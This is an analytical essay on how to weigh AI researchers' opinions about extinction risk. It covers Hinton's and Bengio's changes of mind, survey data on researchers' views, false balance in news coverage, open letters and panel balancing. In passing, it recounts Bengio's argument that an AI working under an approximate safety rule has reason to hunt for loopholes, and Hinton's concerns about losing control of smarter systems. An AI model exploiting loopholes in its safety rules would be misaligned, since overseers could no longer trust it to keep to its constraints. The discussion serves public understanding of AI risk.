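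A more defensible rule is to give a statement less weight the more the speaker gains from people believing it, and more weight if it goes against the speaker's interests. Somebody who discounts Bengio's claims because of $30 million in donations should also discount LeCun's because of $1 billion in investment, to the extent that each man's claims help to bring in the money. That could well mean a larger discount for LeCun on AI in general, though perhaps not on extinction, which his investors may care little about.

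The rule also has to apply to statements against interest. People who find Hinton's warning more credible because he owns shares in Cohere are using it correctly. By the same reasoning, they should take it more seriously if a researcher at LawZero said the danger was much smaller than Bengio thinks than if Nvidia said so.

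## What it shows when a leading researcher changes their mind

Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds about AI in 2023, and people who cite them often treat the change as evidence in addition to the opinion itself. A researcher who calls a technology dangerous after spending fifty years building it seems to deserve extra attention. How much extra weight his opinion should get depends on what exactly he changed his mind about, and on how many other researchers saw the same things and didn't change theirs.

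### Hinton in spring 2023

Hinton tried to make computers more like brains because he assumed that brains were better. He believed this for 49 of his 50 years in the field, according to The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023). TIME (2023) reports that he gave up the belief during February 2023, in what he called a "slow eureka moment".

One reason Hinton changed his mind was PaLM, a Google language model that shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. Another was a comparison with the brain, which has about 100 trillion connections. Language models have far fewer, yet he reckoned that they hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. He made the comparison at a conference that Brown covered in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Copies of a model can also share whatever one of them learns, while a person who understands quantum mechanics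 has to teach it to others slowly. Hinton concluded that digital intelligence might already be better than biological intelligence and just hadn't reached the brain's size.

Geoffrey Hinton told Google in March that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He gave The Spectator three reasons: he was finding technical work harder at 75, he thought his praise of Google would be more credible from outside, and he believed employees censor themselves even when nobody tells them to.

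Hinton's opinion of the danger had changed less than the headlines suggested. In a 2015 New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which New Savanna's *Horikoshi among us today* (2015) quotes, Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and belonged to "the camp that is hopeless", because political systems would use it to terrorise people. He was already using the example of the baby and its mother, and added that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. A footnote in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) lists him among the reputable researchers who were worried. Hinton told The Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat of extinction, which is understandable if it seemed fifty years away.

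So Hinton's reversal was mostly about timing. In the five-claim argument for extinction, suppose someone gives the four later claims 60%, 70%, 60% and 50% (invented figures). If they put the chance of superhuman AI arriving soon at 10%, their estimate of the risk of extinction is 1.3%. If they raise that one number to 80%, their estimate rises to 10%. They would look like a convert, although they hadn't changed their mind about goals, conflict or safeguards. Hinton's reversal is likewise evidence mainly about the first claim, which readers can now judge with three more years of AI progress.

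### Bengio's account of his own change

In August 2023, Bengio described his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about losing control of AI. But he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, so he carried on with his research.

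When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by what it got right. He had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked an ingredient needed for deliberate reasoning. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data. He then cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between five and twenty years.

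Bengio also credits his change of mind to a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023. People convey about 39 bits of information a second when they speak, and computers can exchange vastly more. Hinton argued that any machine built on the principles of human intelligence would therefore automatically surpass humans. Bengio then read more of the safety literature and concluded that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

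His post *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, from the same month, assumes that brains are machines, so human-level AI is possible, and that a computer that learned as well as a person would outperform one because of its memory and speed. It follows that somebody could build a system smarter than people, which raises the familiar worry that its goals could conflict with ours. Bengio could have written this in 2019, since none of it depends on ChatGPT, but the chatbot changed how soon he thought it would matter.

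A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio replied to the objections he kept hearing, many of them from his friend LeCun's side. He argued that even if AI is decades away, laws and treaties can take decades too, and that even if companies would prefer to build safe AI, they can't write down everything that counts as unsafe. An AI with a goal and an approximate safety rule will behave well as long as it can easily reach the goal within the rule. When it can't, it has a reason to look for loopholes, as a company's lawyers do.

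Bengio also wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He makes a reasonable case for this as a rule for governments, because the stakes are so high. As a rule for forming beliefs it is lopsided, since much weaker evidence was enough to alarm him. He says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would really like to be convinced that nobody need worry, and he is probably sincere, but his standard makes him hard to convince.

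Bengio's motives were partly emotional, as he acknowledges. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he hadn't taken the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, and that love, not fear, made him change direction. That doesn't make him wrong. If thinking about his family only led him to look properly at arguments he had been avoiding, the emotion didn't harm his judgement. If it made those arguments seem stronger than they are, readers should discount his change of mind. Bengio can't be sure which happened, and he admits that cognitive biases are probably still affecting him.

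News coverage can make a change of mind seem more dramatic than it was. In May 2023 Fortune quoted Bengio as saying in a BBC interview, "You could say I feel lost", and the BBC put the word "lost" in a headline. Bengio denies ever saying this to the BBC or anyone else. He says he was describing how hard it is to question work he had built his identity on.

### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist who does not build neural networks. He won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds and self-reference. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast episode, Kim asked what terrified him, and he said that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and had assumed that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years off. Now he wavered between five years and twenty.

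Douglas Hofstadter listed chess, Go, translation and then GPT-4 as cases where computers did something he had thought they shouldn't be able to do. It also surprised him that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction, because his own theory of the mind depends on loops. He thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, but he didn't say it was likely. His main fear was that humans would become as insignificant next to AI as cockroaches are next to us.

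According to Melanie Mitchell's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence*, Hofstadter told a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he was "terrified", so his change of mind was less sudden than the podcast made it look. He also kept criticising the technology. The Decoder (2023) quotes his warning that treating language models as reliable authorities will undermine the very nature of truth. He can think without contradiction that GPT-4 is unreliable and that its successors will eclipse us.

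### Researchers who stayed calm, and some who grew calmer

LeCun saw the same chatbots and kept the position he had taken in his 2019 essay. According to VentureBeat, he and Hinton had both defended deep learning in 2022 against critics who said it had hit a wall, so LeCun's calm didn't come from a low opinion of neural networks. Ng wasn't alarmed either. Aidan Gomez told the Associated Press, in a story TRT World ran, that the fears relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination".

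No researcher as famous as Hinton seems to have gone from alarm to calm, but there have been smaller shifts in that direction. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration lowered its forecast slightly. In late 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two younger researchers, found reassurance in the language models that had frightened Hinton, arguing in *AI is easy to control* that these models had turned out easier to steer than people had feared. Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that his work on a safer design had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution, though his warnings since then have been as grave as ever.

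Hinton's estimate of the risk from AI has moved both ways since 2023. When The Spectator pressed him for a number in May 2023, he said somebody who understands very little about two alternatives should say 50%. Later that year he gave about 10%. In January 2024 he joked to students in Chicago that he had timed his life perfectly because he would "die before the end" (Galchen, 2024, *Are We Doomed?*). That summer he said his own impression was above 50%, but he gave 10–20% out of regard for people who thought the risk was lower. In 2025 the idea of giving AI something like maternal instincts made him more hopeful, but in December he told CNN he was probably more worried than before, because AI had progressed faster than he expected.

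Hinton's estimates ranged from 10% to over 50% within little more than a year, which looks more like the result of differently worded questions than of new discoveries. His summer remark also suggests that his published 10–20% was already lowered to account for the sceptics, so averaging it with LeCun's view would count them twice.

### What the change adds to the opinion

Hinton arrived at his present opinion by changing his mind. For a reader who has already given that opinion its proper weight, the reversal is further evidence only if it helps show how reliable the opinion is.

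Hinton's change of mind could make him more reliable, because it shows that evidence can persuade him and he knows the arguments for the view he gave up. It could also make him less reliable. By his own account, he was wrong about brains and computers for 49 years, and people who discover a long-standing error sometimes overcorrect. LeCun's consistency is just as ambiguous. He may have seen no good reason in the events of 2023 to change his mind, or he may hold his view so firmly that no event would have changed it.

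A reversal deserves more weight if it harmed the researcher's own interests and came with new facts. It deserves less if the facts were already public or if researchers who are friends persuaded one another.

| | What it cost | The facts behind it | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | a senior job at Google, at an age when he wanted to do less technical work | PaLM's explanations of jokes, which Google had published in 2022, and the way copies share knowledge | an old pessimism about how governments would use AI |
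| Bengio | an admission that he had been short-sighted, and a change of research field | ChatGPT and GPT-4, which anyone could try | Hinton's talk, and his grandson |
| Hofstadter | beliefs that he had held since his youth | chess, Go, translation and GPT-4, all public | an interview with Hinton |

As with Coxon's resignation, their losses suggest that all three mean what they say, but not that they are right. Hinton had some private evidence from Google's unreleased chatbots, but whatever he saw is far behind what any reader can use today.

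The three changes of mind aren't independent either. They came within months of each other, in response to the same few products. Bengio told the Associated Press in May 2023 that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton and that the main difference was Hinton's pessimistic temperament. Hofstadter was struck by Hinton's remark that part of him regretted his life's work, although Hinton told The Spectator in the same weeks that he didn't really have regrets. If the correlation between their errors is as high as 0.8, their three opinions provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

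### How many reversals to expect by chance

Suppose there are 100 prominent AI researchers, and each has a 5% chance of becoming alarmed for no good reason, perhaps because they had a bad year or were very impressed by a chatbot. On average, five will change their minds, and there is an 88% chance that at least three will, which is enough for a run of headlines.

Now suppose that good reasons for alarm would have converted each researcher with a probability of 20% instead. For one researcher whom a reader picked *in advance*, a conversion has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 in favour of good reasons. Staying calm has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.95, or about 0.84, so it counts slightly against them. For k conversions among the hundred, if the researchers decide independently, the ratio is

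4ᵏ × 0.84¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

| Conversions out of 100 | Likelihood ratio for good reasons |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 1 to 12,000 |
| 11 | about 1 |
| 15 | about 500 |

With five conversions, a reader who sees only the newspapers would count five pieces of evidence for alarm, while a reader who also knows about the other 95 researchers would conclude that the good reasons probably don't exist. Nobody should take the 12,000 seriously, because the numbers are invented and the example assumes that researchers change their minds independently. Real researchers copy each other, which makes large clusters of conversions more likely by chance and small ones less informative. But the direction of the effect is right, and the number of researchers who kept their view matters as much as the number who changed it.

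Nobody has that number for 2023. To get it, someone would have had to ask a fixed list of researchers the same question before ChatGPT and again afterwards. That study would also have identified people who became less worried without saying so publicly.

### Changes that people can see coming

Someone who can predict which way the next piece of evidence will change their belief should change it now. If their beliefs are consistent, the probability they assign today is the average of the probabilities they might assign tomorrow, each weighted by how likely it is.

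Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 2%. He expects to raise his estimate to 10% if next year's model impresses him and lower it to 1% if it doesn't, and he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. The average of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, so his estimate should already be 5.5%. If the model does impress him, he should still go up to 10%, but from 5.5% rather than 2%.

Hofstadter kept underestimating AI. Computers surprised him at chess in the 1990s, then at Go, then at translation, and after three or four such surprises he could have guessed that the next one would frighten him too. Bengio's old reason for not worrying, that human-level AI was far off, has a similar problem. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2070 and thinks it would be dangerous should already assign a substantial risk to the century as a whole. Evidence that AI will come sooner may be a reason to raise that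 figure, but the mere passing of years is not.

Readers can make the same mistake with famous people. Anyone who expects more researchers to warn about AI after the next big release should take those warnings into account beforehand, and then not be swayed much when they come. If everyone expects many researchers to change their minds and they don't, that is evidence for LeCun's side.

### Richard Muller's change of mind on climate

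Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, had doubted the records that showed the world warming because many weather stations were badly placed, cities had grown up around others, and earlier teams had used only some of the stations and adjusted their readings. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth started a project, Berkeley Earth, to address each of these objections. Its donors included a foundation of Charles Koch, whose company refines oil and who had long funded opponents of climate policy.

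The team used tens of thousands of stations, far more than earlier groups had, and checked whether very rural sites showed a different trend. They found that the land had warmed by about 1.4°C in 250 years, and their results roughly agreed with the earlier records where the two overlapped. In July 2012 Muller called himself "a converted skeptic" in the New York Times and wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause.

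Muller's reversal came with new work, and he had stated his doubts beforehand. But anyone who can read the analysis can judge it without relying on his change of mind, and most climate scientists thought he had confirmed what they already knew. His claim about causes rested on how closely the temperature curve followed carbon dioxide, and Judith Curry, who had worked with the project, found that part unconvincing. Muller had also been less of a sceptic than the story makes him seem. In 2003 he wrote that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would probably turn out to be the greatest pollutant in history.

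The conversion didn't persuade Anthony Watts, a prominent sceptical blogger. He had promised in 2011 to accept the project's result even if it proved him wrong, but he rejected it when it came.

None of the reversals on AI came with anything like Muller's analysis. Hinton and Bengio reacted to other people's products, and they have no data set of past machine takeovers to reanalyse. But they or LeCun could still name in advance a test result that would change their minds, as Muller did.

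### An experiment with a convert

In *Conversion messages and attitude change* (2019), Benjamin Lyons and colleagues tested whether a convert persuades people better than an ordinary advocate. Their convert was Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who once destroyed fields of genetically modified crops and later came to support them. More than 650 Americans each watched one of three clips from a talk he gave. In the first, he only argued for the crops. In the second, he also said that he used to oppose them and had changed his mind. In the third, he explained at more length why he had changed it.

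Both conversion clips improved attitudes to the crops more than the plain argument did, and the longer explanation worked no better than the shorter one. The researchers had thought that Lynas's change of mind might work as a costly signal and make him seem more trustworthy, but it didn't noticeably do so. Instead, viewers of the conversion clips rated his arguments as stronger, which statistically accounted for the improvement in attitudes.

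The paper's subtitle, *Strong arguments, not costly signals*, may make this sound more rational than it was. All three groups heard a case for the crops, but the case seemed better when it came with a story about a convert. The story may have contained reasons of its own, such as answers to objections that viewers shared. Or people may have felt persuaded first and then rated the arguments more highly. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't randomly assign how strong the arguments seemed. In that case, Hinton's story could make his argument about subgoals feel more convincing without making it any better. A reader can guard against this by imagining the same argument from someone who had always believed it.

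### When star scientists die

Max Planck complained that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die, not because anyone convinces them. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose stars were still alive.

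After a star scientist died, their collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars controlled journals or grants when they died, so most hadn't been blocking rivals directly. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them, or to have found the field too committed to their way of seeing things.

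This is good evidence that eminence can slow a field down, at least in the life sciences. It doesn't show that the stars refused to change their minds, because the study counts papers, not opinions. It also can't help anyone choose between Hinton and LeCun, who are both stars with loyal collaborators. AI companies may also care less than university departments about a laureate's approval.

Hinton and Bengio gave up their old position while alive, which may have had a similar effect on newcomers. A young researcher who voiced worries about extinction in 2021 risked looking foolish, but by the end of 2023 could cite two Turing Award winners who shared them. Some of those who have spoken up since then had probably been worried all along, so they formed their opinions independently of Hinton, even if he influenced when they spoke. Others became worried because Hinton did, so their agreement adds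 little to his statements.

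## Whether the public split distorts what people think experts believe

Someone who sees Hinton warn about extinction and LeCun dismiss it may conclude that about half of AI researchers expect disaster, the other half see no danger, and hardly anyone is in between. That viewer would be mistaken about what researchers think, even if their own view of the risk were sensible. A viewer could also get the size of the two camps right but wrongly assume that their members are all as far apart as Hinton and LeCun.

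### How press coverage could mislead

Programmes pair guests who disagree, so the audience sees one person for each side. Quotations make the gap look wider. Bengio's phrase "playing Russian roulette with humanity" and LeCun's "zero concerns" are easy to repeat, but a researcher's estimate that the risk is between 2% and 15%, depending on the definition, is harder to fit in a headline. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows a copy of one of Coxon's resignation posts with 24.1 million views.

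Reporters also name experts without giving the numbers readers need. Zeteo's headline cites nine experts who warn that AI could kill us all "very soon", but doesn't indicate what share of experts agree with them. International Business Times put five people under one headline, although Hinton accepts a figure of 10% while Yudkowsky rejects percentages and expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. The article does acknowledge that the five disagree on the odds. Chivers (2026) is headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, but its summary line quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, not extinction, and gives no number.

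Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, was more open about how it chose its interviewees. It published interviews with twelve current and former AI lab employees, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade says that it approached people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree. It also says that safety teams are over-represented, but most people who see a clip of Irving's interview won't read these caveats.

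### What larger groups of researchers think

The best measure of expert opinion is the fourth survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016. In December 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. It analysed 1,580 responses and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, gives the main results.

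Respondents to one question estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. The table combines 1,489 people's answers to three versions of the question. The first two rows come from subtracting Portfolio's figures.

| Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | Share of respondents |
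|---|---|
| below 10% | 49% |
| 10% or more, but below 25% | 25% |
| 25% or more | 26% |

A viewer who guessed from a one-against-one debate that half of researchers put the risk at 10% or more would be about right, but only by luck. The viewer would be wrong to assume that the other half agree with LeCun, because that half includes people who answer 5%, and they are hardly dismissing the danger. The two-to-one split among the laureates suggests that two-thirds of researchers are worried, which is too high if "worried" means 10% or more and may well be too low if it means anything above 1%.

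Hinton's 10% is also the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, so he isn't at the extreme end of the field. He is probably somewhat more worried than the median respondent, because his figure was for everyone's death within ten years, while the survey question had no time limit and included outcomes short of death. Still, a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more on that broader question.

Many researchers are both hopeful and fearful about AI. In the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Field found the same kind of overlap in a smaller survey. Researchers' views on what to do don't follow the laureates' split either. When asked in 2024 what pace of AI development would make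 them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

The quarrel may also make researchers seem more preoccupied with extinction than they are. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI helping to spread false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

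The wording of a question also affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 round, the share of respondents who put the risk above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on which version of the question they read. The effect was much larger for timelines in the 2024 survey. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines are as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when every occupation could be automated. A reporter could make the field sound excited or relaxed by choosing which date to print.

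The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel provides a second measure of expert opinion. In late spring, the institute asked the panel about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Bloomberg considers these polls the best available attempt at an answer, and concludes that AI probably won't kill us all but that the odds remain worryingly high. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. So the executives whom journalists quote aren't typical of experts on that question either.

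### The researchers who didn't answer

The main weakness of the AI Impacts survey is that only about 10% of the people it invited responded. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the others, their true share would be 34%, not the survey's 51%. If they were half as likely to respond, it would be 68%. Nobody knows which is closer, and either would change the comparison with the laureates.

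AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misconceptions have led people to underrate the survey's methods. That may be true, but good methods can't reveal the opinions of people who never replied. Portfolio also reports that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

The answers also predate the Hugging Face attack by a year and a half. Cybernews ran a newer poll in the first nine days of October 2026, but it had only 103 respondents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Even a random sample of that size could be off by about ten percentage points, so the poll is weak evidence of any change since 2024. It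 is consistent with most people in the field holding views between the extremes.

### Koehler's experiments

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether a quotation from each side affects how people see the balance of expert opinion. He gave every participant the true numbers, which made his hypothesis harder to confirm.

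The first experiments used film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and then estimated its overall score out of 100. Five of the films had mostly good reviews and five had divided the critics. Participants who also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film, although the effect was small. In the first experiment, the average estimate for the well-reviewed films fell from 90.0 to 88.4. In a version that made people rate each excerpt, and so presumably read it, the average fell further, from 88.9 to 84.0.

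Koehler then turned to economics, using a real panel of economists at leading American universities. Each participant saw one of four statements and the panel's verdict on it.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
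| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some of the 393 participants also read comments from two economists, one who agreed and one who disagreed. On the carbon tax and taxi fares, these readers perceived clearly less agreement than people who saw only the percentages, and they were less willing to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On wages and the minimum wage, where the economists were divided, the comments made little difference.

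One of Koehler's three measures of perceived agreement was how many of another twenty economists people thought would agree with the statement. This is the closest of the three to asking how big each camp is. On that measure alone, the effect wasn't statistically significant. So the comments may have blurred people's general sense of agreement more than their estimates of how many economists agree.

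When people are swayed by two comments despite having the full count in front of them, Koehler thinks they may not be allowing enough for how the comments were chosen. He cites an older experiment in which people watched an interview with a prison guard and generalised from him to other guards, even when they knew the interviewers had picked him for his unusual cruelty. Two opposing comments may also lead people to think in terms of two sides and move their estimates towards an even split, or the conflict itself may make everything seem less certain.

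In some of the film experiments, another group read two typical reviews instead of two extreme ones. In the experiment where Koehler asked about agreement, these readers thought the critics agreed more than did people who saw only the table. So replacing Hinton and LeCun with two moderate researchers might instead lead viewers to underestimate how widely opinion varies.

His results may not fully apply to AI. None of the experiments was about science, and the participants were online workers who earned 25 cents for a few minutes' work. They also saw the true counts, which television audiences usually don't, so two guests may influence viewers more. But the economics experiment suggests that paired quotations distort people's view of expert opinion mostly when experts agree, and AI researchers disagree about extinction.

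### What the public believes about AI researchers

Recent polls are mostly about people's own fears. Dima's *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (2026) reports on a poll that Politico commissioned in six Western countries. More than half of the respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and the share was close to two-thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Neither result shows how many researchers people believe are worried.

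Dima also reports that the public regards researchers' warnings as genuine. That comes closer to measuring what people think experts believe, but it only covers whether people think the researchers are sincere. Someone who thinks Hinton is sincere could still think he is either almost alone in his view or typical of researchers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk with researchers. Before the discussion began, attendees answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. The attendees' average answer was 50.5%, while the researchers' answers had an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The gap could have several causes besides alarming news coverage. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, the two surveys were more than two years apart, and the organisers had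 changed the wording. They also asked attendees for their own estimates, not for a guess at what researchers think.

It also helps to know whom journalists quote. In 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute studied eight months of British news coverage of AI. A third of the people and organisations that reporters used as sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, though, and didn't measure what readers concluded.

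Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. They could show a random half of a sample an interview with Hinton and LeCun, show the other half something unrelated, and ask everyone to guess how AI researchers answered the AI Impacts question. If the interview distorts beliefs as the hypothesis suggests, the first group should place too many researchers near zero and at the top, and too few in between.

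### What a list of signatures can show

Famous researchers also use their authority to show agreement, by signing joint statements. The best-known is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all signed it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

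A signed statement shows that its signatories accept its wording. A few respected signatories are enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist is worried. But the list of names doesn't show what share of researchers agree, because nobody counts the people who refused to sign, ignored the request or never received it.

The number of signatures on an open letter can still impress people. More than 1,250 AI researchers signed the 2026 open letter Pacing the Frontier, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. If all of them had been on AI Impacts' mailing list, they would have made up about 6% of it. The letter doesn't show whether the other 94% agreed. Signatories also influence one another, so a long list contains far fewer independent opinions than names.

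A short statement also hides how strongly people agree with it. Researchers who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 90% could both have signed the 2023 sentence. Retellings tend to make the wording stronger. Information Age says that the signatories of Pacing the Frontier "begged" the American government to slow AI down, but in the passage it quotes, they say that society "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to do so. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, supported the letter, but wanting the option to slow AI down doesn't commit him to using it now.

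Readers can learn more from a joint paper. In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio published one with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and others. Their agreement on a text is mildly informative because some of them work for rival companies, though the wording may be a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone. Readers can also judge the paper's argument directly.

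The same limits apply to lists on the other side. LeCun and Ng signed a statement in favour of open AI development that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised in October 2023, but it is no better a measure of how many researchers are unworried about AI. The Oregon Petition is the clearest example of how such lists can mislead. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees signed it to deny that greenhouse gases were causing dangerous warming, but they were well under 1% of Americans with such degrees, and few were climate scientists.

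### Whether the climate comparison holds

The idea that balanced reporting can mislead comes largely from research on climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that it was entirely natural. The public still underestimates how far climate scientists agree. The *Consensus Handbook* puts the agreement at 97% and the public's average guess at about 67%, and says that only 13% of Americans know it is above 90%. Balanced reporting may be one cause, but another may be that fossil-fuel companies and their allies spent years promoting the impression that scientists disagreed.

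Two climate scientists picked at random would disagree about whether humans are warming the planet only about 6% of the time, so a televised debate between one who accepts this and one who denies it is very unrepresentative. Two random respondents to the AI Impacts survey would fall on opposite sides of the 10% line half the time. In about a quarter of pairs, one would say 25% or more and the other less than 10%. A televised argument between AI researchers exaggerates how often they disagree, but by much less than the climate debate did.

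So it is mostly wrong to accuse a programme of false balance for inviting one researcher who is worried about extinction and one who isn't. Critics would have a better case if the two guests left the impression that nobody holds a view between theirs, or that researchers disagree about everything. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. That is less agreement than there was on Koehler's carbon tax, but it is still a large majority, and a viewer could easily miss it after listening to Hinton and LeCun for an hour.

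The climate comparison also works only if the majority is probably right. Climate scientists agree because of measurements and well-tested physics. AI researchers have no comparable basis for an answer of 10%, and Portfolio reports that the survey team urges caution with the figures. Correcting the public's idea of what researchers think might therefore not bring people much closer to the truth about extinction.

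One remedy from climate reporting may also work for AI. *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* (Northwestern University, 2022) describes an experiment in which presenting both sides led audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. Participants gave less weight to climate deniers when they also read a statement emphasising the broader consensus. Koehler's results suggest that such a statement reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. AI researchers have no consensus to report, but a reporter could say that about half of those who answered a large survey put the risk at 10% or more, and that nine in ten of those invited didn't answer. Those two facts would also improve an article that lists nine frightened experts and nobody else.

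## Choosing and balancing the members of an expert panel

A broadcaster can balance a debate by inviting one guest from each side. A government that wants a scientific assessment has to pick a dozen or more people who can write something together, and it might aim for at least three kinds of balance:

- Disciplines. The panel needs the knowledge its question calls for. For extinction that includes viruses and institutions as well as neural networks.
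- Countries. Governments are more likely to trust a report if their own experts helped to write it.
- Viewpoints. If every member starts from the same answer, nobody is likely to notice what is wrong with it.

Choosing members for their expertise can conflict with balancing nationalities. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN's AI panel, allows at most two members of any nationality. The United States and China therefore hold four of the 40 seats together, although their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A panel chosen only for knowledge of those models would have far more members from both countries.

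Choosing panel members from many countries doesn't guarantee a range of opinion, since researchers from 37 countries may all have read the same papers. Members who disagree may also lack the same expertise. For example, twelve machine-learning researchers from California could hold twelve different opinions about extinction even if none of them knew how a virus spreads.

### "Fairly balanced" in American law

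The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers most committees that advise the US government, requires their membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work they have to do. It also requires safeguards against improper influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. The Act doesn't define which points of view count, and judges have struggled to apply the balance requirement.

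In 1983 a federal appeals court heard a challenge to the executive committee of President Reagan's survey of government waste, which business executives ran. People who depended on food aid complained that nobody on the committee spoke for them. The court accepted the committee because its job was to apply private-sector management to government, and executives were suitable for that. Six years later the same court heard a complaint that a food-safety committee had no consumer advocates, and the three judges disagreed. One thought the requirement that committees be balanced was too vague for a court to enforce, one found the committee balanced, and one found it unbalanced. Other appeals courts have since disagreed about whether judges can hear such cases.

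The government did lose a clear case in 2020, when a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing broke the Act because every member came from law enforcement.

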